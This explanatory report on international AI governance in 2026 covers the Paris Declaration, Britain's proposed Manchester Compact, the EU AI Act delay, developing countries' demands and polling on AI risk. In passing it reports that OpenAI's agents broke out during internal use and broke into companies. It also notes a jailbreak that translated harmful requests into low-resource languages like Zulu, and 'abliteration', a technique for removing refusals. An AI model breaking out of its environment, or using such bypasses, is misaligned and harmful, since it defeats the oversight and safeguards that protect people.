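Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders picked the wrong problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that people are losing control of the companies, and that a world agreement would take years while those companies carried on. He wants authorities to enforce existing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that a treaty is slow, but hacking laws usually require intent, and a prosecutor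 would struggle to show that OpenAI meant its agents to break into anything. Governments can also enforce the laws they have while they negotiate new ones.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, a smaller group went further. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the signatories listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

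The developers committed to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This commitment covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke out, whereas the September statement focuses on tests before release.

Other commitments are softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse it. The signatories recognise the value of better incident reporting and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. They did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, which would let a government without its own testing institute compare models. The policymakers also promised confidential channels for employees who want to report a danger without losing their jobs.

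The shutdown commitment covers only models still within the developer's control, which excludes open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge both the benefits of open models and the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusals. Hugging Face and Mistral AI would have found it hard to sign a stricter commitment because their businesses depend on open models.

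### Britain between Washington and everyone else

In less than two years Britain refused one international declaration on AI, stayed out of another and signed a third. When it and the United States declined to sign at the Paris summit in February 2025, Downing Street denied that the Trump administration had influenced it, Thred reported. In September 2026 Prime Minister Burnham called for global principles in New York, but Britain did not join the 20 other countries that launched their own that week. The Armenian news site Mitk reported that, according to a person familiar with the government's thinking, it feared that signing formal agreements at that stage would alienate the White House. By November it was willing to sign a text that three big American AI companies had also signed, which probably looked less like a challenge to Washington.

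Britain's best claim to leadership on AI is its access to frontier models, which it could lose. That access depends on the permission of the US government, the one Britain most needs to persuade. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that no other country outside the United States has access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But in the week of Burnham's UN speech, it emerged that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed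 that they posed no threat to American systems.

Burnham made his strongest statement on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said nations must draw a line in the sand and humans must always keep control of AI. He relied on a letter from the institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. It also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A cyberattack had just forced some services at Britain's work and pensions ministry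 offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. As 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes it, the compact would have four parts:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
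3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third are close to what Altman and Amodei requested at the Security Council, so the companies are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The first is much harder. If the institute is right about the evidence, developers cannot currently show that they will be able to step in when their systems become far more capable. Taken literally, the principle would then require them to stop before building such systems, though Burnham has not said whether he means that.

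The fourth part is thin. It doesn't cover computing power or countries without any, which is odd in a proposal for a group that includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union.

### The plan for the G20

Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then implemented itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). That method is an encouraging precedent, but the United States may have less reason to cooperate on AI. In 2008 every large economy, including the American one, was already losing money. Trump believes his country is winning in AI, and wrote in September that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president.

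British officials seem to have a two-stage plan. They first want agreement on technical standards, many of which already exist in draft. Companies could largely police their own compliance. The second stage, a formal global deal, would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the chair from the United States. Officials do not expect a separate session on technology there. The leaders' summit that would adopt the compact is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

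This timetable conflicts with Burnham's own warning to MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. He wants the work to begin at once. Politico reports that his team was still writing the four principles the weekend before he presented them, and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they need a great deal more work. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that a White House official said, before a meeting of G20 ministers in September, that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to regulate AI. The compact, as Burnham has described it, would not need a new organisation, which makes it easier for Washington to accept but leaves unclear who would notice if a member ignored it.

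### Why Britain has no AI law yet

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The British government has not introduced a bill. It now intends to seek international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced one that would prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

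Britain has a reasonable case for waiting. Most of the companies it would regulate are American and could launch their models elsewhere. They also voluntarily let the AI Security Institute see unreleased models, and a strict law might make them less willing to do so. A British power to switch off a dangerous model would do little good if the same model kept running in the United States.

But the case is weaker for some rules than for others. Without other governments' agreement, Britain could require companies to report serious incidents, as California already does for some of them, and it would cost a large developer very little. The government is considering this, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Such a law would also help Britain abroad, where Burnham is asking other governments for commitments that his own has not turned into law.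 If the G20 talks fail to produce a compact, Britain will also have no law of its own.

### The European Union and its postponed rules

The EU, unlike Britain, has a broad AI law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover.

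In 2026 the EU began to ease the Act. Camara (2026) reports in *EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules* that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone some of the Act's obligations.

The delay matters less for the most extreme dangers, because the Commission proposed delaying mainly the rules on high-risk uses and left the duties of frontier developers in place. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were not ready. OpenAI still has to report a serious incident, but a person wrongly rejected for a job by software will wait longer for protection. Critics who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harm could fairly cite this as an example. The delay also makes it harder for European diplomats to tell other countries that binding law is practical.

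The EU wants to go further on testing. According to Axios (2026), its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in September that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access. She said it was discussing this with the G7.

The EU also wants Washington to accept its laws and give it access to advanced AI models, which are difficult to get at the same time. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in July the EU told the Americans its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The week before, it had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, while the White House was restricting its access to frontier models. At the G7 summit in Évian, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides gain if Europe can use the best models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer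 ties on AI*. The Commission is also planning large computing centres of its own, called "gigafactories", though critics say Europe remains years behind.

France has gone furthest in seeking independence. Macron said at the UN that he did not want anyone to become a "vassal" of a major power, and proposed that countries pool their money to build an advanced open-source model, UNN reports. Engineers in any participating country could examine the model, which fits his wish for audits that do not depend on a few companies. No foreign president could withdraw it, but its makers could not withdraw it either, even if it proved capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. A model a year or so behind the frontier would give most countries the independence they need for hospitals and government offices, with less danger, though Macron seems to want a more advanced one.

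### Who puts access first?

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue, told UN News that developing countries fear AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, pointed out that some countries still struggle with internet connections. Governments that ask for "access" therefore want different things. Some need electricity and cables, others need chips and engineers, and others have all of these but want a say in the rules.

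In its Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, the African Union treats AI mainly as a means of development. It asks members to build infrastructure, data and skills, and to reduce the risks. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a fund of $60 billion. By comparison, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres in that financial year.

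The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, cares more about procedure, which is why it wanted a link between governments and the scientific panel. Brazil stresses the power of companies. President Lula's attack on them in September followed a declaration by the BRICS countries, which Brazil chaired in 2025. The BRICS leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and fair payment for the data that companies use. The demand for payment is close to Pope Leo's on the ownership of data. It would send some of the profits to the people whose writing and pictures trained the models, without requiring anyone to build a data centre.

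India wants both access to AI and safeguards on it. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a "global compact on AI", with human oversight, safety by design, transparency, and strict limits on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also said technology should be open source and global, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. Much of this resembles what Burnham proposed a year later. Britain would have a better chance of winning over developing countries if it treated the Manchester Compact as a continuation of Modi's idea, but it would also have to adopt his position on access.

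At the Johannesburg summit, such countries got the G20 to agree on the importance of sharing AI, but without the support of the United States, whose companies own most of it. The summit's declaration called for AI that is "development-oriented" and for help with skills and digital infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The United States stayed away and did not join the declaration.

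Turobov (2025) is more hopeful in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*. He and his colleagues examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI governance as a race or rivalry. He takes this as evidence that cooperation can last through a pandemic and a war. This evidence is weak because the United States and China both had to approve the documents, and neither would have approved an accusation that it was racing.

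South Korea fits neither group well. President Lee spoke at the UN about inequality and offered to host a global AI hub, but his government also wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The country has had a broad AI law since January 2026. It has a technology agreement with the United States, and its companies make most of the specialised memory in advanced AI chips, so it has more to fear from losing its place in the American supply chain than from exclusion.

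### Should a poor country worry about catastrophe first?

A minister in a poor country can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and still put computing power first, because a small budget does more good there, even if a catastrophe may be the much larger harm. Spending the money on internet connections, training and a modest data centre could help clinics and schools within a few years, while spending it on AI safety would have almost no effect on what OpenAI does.

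Local capacity also matters for safety. A government with no engineers has to take a foreign company's word that a model is safe, and the company may hardly have tested it in that country's languages. Researchers at Brown University found in 2023 that they could often get past GPT-4's refusals by translating a harmful request into Zulu or another language with little training data. Developers have improved their models since, but the risk remains in languages they rarely test. According to Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race*, companies at the New Delhi summit promised evaluations in more languages. These would help with both access and safety.

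An AI disaster would hurt poor countries too, and probably more than rich ones. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Clinics in poor countries would face the same shortage of supplies if an engineered virus spread. A cyberattack like the one on Britain's pensions ministry would do more damage in a country with few specialists to repair the systems. If people lost control of AI altogether, poor countries would suffer regardless of who had built it.

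This reply is right about what poor countries have at stake, but it doesn't give them any more influence over the outcome. It supports steps that take few resources, such as voting for safeguards, signing statements and asking for incident reports. Kenya and South Africa signed the September statement and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, and none of them had to give up any computers to do so. Governments do face a choice between access and safety in their national budgets, but much less so in diplomacy.

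The two aims sometimes conflict. Open-weight models are the cheapest route to independence, but they are also the hardest to control after release. Security rules can also deny people access. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the question of who counts as a trusted partner then dominated the G7's discussion of AI, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. If some of America's closest allies could lose access this way, a West African government has good reason to ask what "safety" will mean for it.

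Most poor countries are asking for enough computing power to run and adapt existing models. Training a frontier model takes far more, with tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place. Rules on the largest training projects would therefore affect almost none of the developing world's requests.

### What can these countries bargain with?

The EU has about 450 million people, most of them fairly rich, and few large companies want to leave it. American developers therefore prepare for the AI Act even when they dislike it. But they can delay products there instead of leaving, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its new models because of regulatory uncertainty. India has more people than the EU and appeals strongly to companies seeking users, but they earn less per user there.

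Control over chips and their supply chains looks like the strongest leverage other governments have. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, the AI industry would slow within a few years. The Dutch government is very unlikely to try this, because the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some legal control over them, and because the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence. A country is more likely to use its place in the supply chain to ask for a say in decisions about AI. Omran Sharaf, an official at the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that trusted partners should help to design the controls on AI rather than have them imposed. His country can offer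 money and energy for data centres.

Data gives governments less leverage than it seems to, because companies have already copied most of what is public on the internet and no government can take it back. Recordings in languages with few speakers online, or a national health service's records, are more valuable because companies cannot get them elsewhere.

The developing countries' main strength is their votes. The Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the seats in the General Assembly, enough to create and fund UN bodies over American objections, but not to oblige a company to do anything. Rivalry between the great powers gives these countries a little more leverage, since a government that dislikes American terms can turn to China's cheaper models or join WAICO. Threatening to switch is a good way to negotiate price and access but a poor way to get safety measures, because a developer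 that fears losing customers has less reason to add restrictions.

Britain has expertise in AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that many countries wanted to learn from the methods of Britain's AI Security Institute after it showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says more than 12,500 people work in a British industry that checks AI systems for customers. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reports that Britain and Canada agreed in October to work on compatible security standards, exchange information on emerging risks and explore joint evaluations. Governments can share methods without American approval, but they still need a model to test.

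These countries would have more influence if they acted together. A common rule in Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and South Korea would cover too many customers for any developer to ignore. But nearly all of them have their own arrangements with the United States on chips, defence or early access to models, and any country that moved first could lose its arrangement. One senior figure told Politico that Britain would have to build something like a coalition of the willing. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who has represented the country in UN work on AI, fears that if Britain hesitates for too long, France, Canada and the EU will organise the coalition without it.

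## Does the way AI danger is described change what people and governments support?

Popes, campaigners and governments without a leading AI company have to persuade the governments that have one. Experiments show that a warning can make people think AI is more dangerous, though usually only slightly. Stories about extinction don't seem to make people worry less about present harms. Most people already want AI regulated, but few American voters make it a priority, and by autumn 2026 those voters were starting to divide by party. There is much less evidence about what persuades governments.

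### Five descriptions of AI danger

Framing means describing an issue in a way that emphasizes some of its features, causes and remedies over others. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer response was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as letting 400 people die, which is the same outcome, only 22% did.

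Different descriptions of AI danger usually make different claims about the facts. If AI is a race that one country will win, the best policy is different than if it is a technology that threatens everyone, so someone who changes their mind after hearing one of these descriptions may have learned something.

| Description | Who uses it | Remedy it suggests | Whom it may put off |
|---|---|---|---|
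| Shared catastrophe | Bengio, Amodei, Altman | Common tests, incident reports, limits on development | People who find it far-fetched; governments with more immediate needs |
| Race for dominance | Trump, the AI Action Plan | Fast development, few rules, controls on exports | Countries that would have to pick a side |
| Threat to human dignity | Pope Leo, Archbishop Mullally | Human responsibility for decisions, protection of children and workers | People who reject the churches' other teachings |
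| Unequal power and access | Lula, the Group of 77 | Computing power, skills and a part in writing the rules | Companies and countries with a lead to lose |
| Exaggerated alarm | Trump, Kratsios | Existing law and voluntary standards | People who are already worried |

Many speakers describe AI danger in more than one way. Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI is about both dignity and power. Trump says both that countries are racing for dominance in AI and that the alarm about it is exaggerated. Those two claims fit together slightly awkwardly, since a technology powerful enough to decide which country dominates is probably powerful enough to cause a disaster.

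Talk of catastrophe can annoy people in poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It accepts that existential risks matter but objects to ranking them first. It cites misinformation in Kenya that predates today's chatbots. The objection is mostly about whose problems get money and attention, so a better estimate of extinction risk would not answer it.

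Chicago computer scientist Henry Hoffmann thought that Trump's and Guterres's speeches at the UN each pushed people "to pick a team" instead of thinking about the real risks, Boston 25 News reported.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments to test the common complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines covered only existential risks, another's only immediate harms, and the third's only benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style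 of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not explain the results.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is about the same as one reader in four moving up one point. The effect on a ten-point scale was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for the number of hypotheses they tested.

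Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest study found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

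This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about deepfakes. It doesn't settle whether institutions get distracted, because participants could rate both dangers as serious without having to choose between them, while a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

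Five headlines are also far less than people encounter in real politics, where they hear rival descriptions for months from people they trust and people they don't. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that when people hear competing frames, the strength of an argument matters more than how often they hear it.

Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is a poor message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest extinction messages work less well because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely. But *From Catastrophic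 to Concrete* dates from November 2025, before AI agents broke into companies and frightened some governments. A campaign about jobs may also win support for retraining schemes without doing anything about loss of control.

### What people in seven countries would choose

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

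Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when respondents rated them separately, so most seem to prefer almost any regulation to none.

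Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most for a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. The preference for safety was also weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant. International rules were more popular for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing.

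People preferred safety more strongly if they thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Whether they were on the left or right made no difference. Combined with Hoes and Gilardi's results, this suggests that warnings could slightly increase support for safety rules. But neither study tests the whole chain from warning to perceived risk to policy, and the link between perceived risk and policy is only a correlation.

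### Does mentioning China change the answer?

There is weaker evidence that describing AI as a race with China changes opinion. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans whether they wanted policies that would develop AI as quickly as possible. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share saying yes rose 14 points to 33%, still a minority. The poll had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the warning.

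Another poll, in December 2025, asked American voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% put speed first.

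CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most thought the United States needs to develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow development down. Those two wishes are compatible if China slows down too. However, 74% of Americans surveyed by America's New Majority Project did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI.

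People can support a treaty despite distrust. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies might use them anyway. After hearing both sides, 74% favoured the treaty, which included an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was almost the same across the parties, but down from 81% in 2024. The result probably overstates support for a broader treaty, because a ban on one kind of weapon is easier to picture than limits on general-purpose AI.

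### From concern to priority to votes

Polls on AI are easy to misread because small changes in wording produce very different numbers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Despite their different wording, all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

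Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can reasonably be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, so this 73% is not the share of Americans who expect extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% said the risk of human extinction from AI was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

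People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction often still put other political issues first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The survey came before the worst incidents of the summer, and concern has probably risen since. The title is a bit unfair, because people can care about extinction and still vote on food prices, especially when neither candidate offers a plan to prevent extinction.

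Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In a Politico poll the same month, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Presumably, some of those who chose a pause would have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

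In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

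It is hard to tell whether any of this changed votes in November. About 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, so a voter who wanted stricter rules had no obvious party to choose. The Democrats' victory is weak evidence that it did, because voters were most concerned about economic issues. In one October poll, 65% of adults blamed Trump's policies for higher prices (Scanlon, 2026, *Trump pushes ahead on AI in face of ongoing concerns*). Data centres were prominent in several races, but people oppose them for many reasons, and electricity bills are a more familiar reason than loss of control.

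Outside the United States, attitudes toward AI vary a lot. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries, almost as many people said AI made them nervous as excited, and many said both. In the Asia-Pacific region, 64% were excited and 39% nervous, compared with 39% and 56% in Europe, according to *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary. North America was close to even, with 47% excited and 50% nervous. A separate survey of 15 countries found the most optimism in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of that survey's respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years.

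These differences match what governments ask for, since many of the more hopeful countries put access to AI first. People who are optimistic about AI can still want rules for it. Indians were among the most hopeful in that survey but preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

### Whose survival is at stake?

Securitisation is a theory of what happens when politicians call something an existential threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker declares that something valuable, such as a nation, faces destruction. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. Otherwise, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. The theory is about how threats gain political power, so it applies whether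 or not the threat is real.

The exceptional measures that people support on AI depend much on whom the speaker describes as being in danger. If the technology itself endangers humanity, rival governments face a shared threat and might even let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. A warning that a rival nation will get the technology first instead supports a crash programme with few safety checks. Both kinds of speaker can agree that AI is immensely powerful, and a general who hears Amodei predict "a country of geniuses in a data centre" could reasonably conclude that his own country must have it first.

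Warnings about nuclear weapons preceded both failed and successful attempts at cooperation. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the UN that the world had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and would not surrender its veto over punishments. It tested its own bomb in 1949. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries agreed on a direct line between their capitals and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Warnings of annihilation were common in both periods, so the description alone cannot explain why cooperation failed in one and succeeded in the other. The experience of nearly going to war and the Soviet Union's own arsenal probably mattered more.

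Some evidence suggests that people who fear AI can also support its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses, contrary to what the researchers expected. People who saw AI as beneficial were also much more supportive. Fear may make people want their own side to be armed, or people who think AI is powerful may rate both its dangers and its military value highly. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

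Exceptional measures can also hurt democratic debate, which is one reason Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics. The Trump administration's bar on foreigners using new models and its unpublished testing framework may both be defensible, but voters and allies cannot easily check whether they are.

### Is the race real, or only rhetoric?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race, even if no race existed, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make governments less willing to talk to one another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this has largely happened. It finds that people in both the United States and China use the race as an argument against regulation, and that international initiatives have shrunk to statements of principle as a result. It cites the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said in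 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Some critics go further and deny that the race exists in the form politicians describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now calls the race a dangerous fiction, and the journalist Garrison Lovely, who accuses American "China hawks" of manufacturing it.

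The obvious reply is that companies and governments are visibly competing. Chinese companies release models nearly as capable as the best American ones, American agencies accuse them of copying, and each government restricts exports to protect its lead. If the US government stopped calling this a race, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another and with Moonshot.

Both sides are partly right because "race" can mean several things. Commercial competition and military interest in AI are real. The claim that one country will reach superintelligence first and then dominate permanently is much more speculative, and it is the one that best supports rejecting safety rules. A lead of a few months in chatbots would hardly justify the same risks. The US government's approval of chip sales to China also suggests that it doesn't fully believe the first country to get there will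 dominate permanently.

Countries can negotiate limits while racing each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles in 1972. People who want cooperation may therefore be making a mistake when they call the AI race imaginary, because officials who can see the competition will stop listening. It would be more persuasive to say that the race is real and that both sides could lose it.

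### Will AI divide people as climate change did?

Climate change has become a party issue in the United States. In Gallup polls analysed by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said so. The science had become stronger over those years, so better evidence alone does not bring the parties together.

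Many people judge a complicated issue partly by what politicians they trust say about it, which political scientists call following elite cues. People can also react against politicians they dislike, so a cause can lose supporters because of who takes it up. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found signs of this on climate change, where Republican voters became more sceptical as news coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians.

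The table shows how far AI opinion had divided by autumn 2026.

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Politico, September 2026 (by 2024 vote) | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
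| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The Pew figures come from *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which notes that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. The earlier YouGov result comes from YouGov (2026), and the later one from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

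Most of these questions differ, so the rows do not form a trend. The two about speed are the most similar, and on these the gap grew from 5 points to about 25 in a few months. Different organisations asked them, which could explain some of the change but probably not all of it. Trump's speech to the General Assembly cannot have started the division, because YouGov finished its September survey the day before. By then he was already rejecting limits on AI, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

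The parties still agree on much. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters in each party thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, presented this as a shared fear, but a gap appeared when those who saw a significant or moderate risk were added, bringing the totals to 72% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters. CBS News found that views did not closely follow partisanship, and most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control. So far, the parties seem to disagree more about how serious the danger is and how fast to develop AI than about whether people should stay in charge.

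AI also differs from climate change in ways that could slow the partisan split. Republicans hear conflicting messages from their own side, since Steve Bannon and several evangelical leaders want strict limits while the president mocks the fears. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also warn publicly about the dangers of their product, whereas oil companies spent years casting doubt on such warnings about theirs. The AI executives may not be very persuasive, however, because 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

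### What moves governments?

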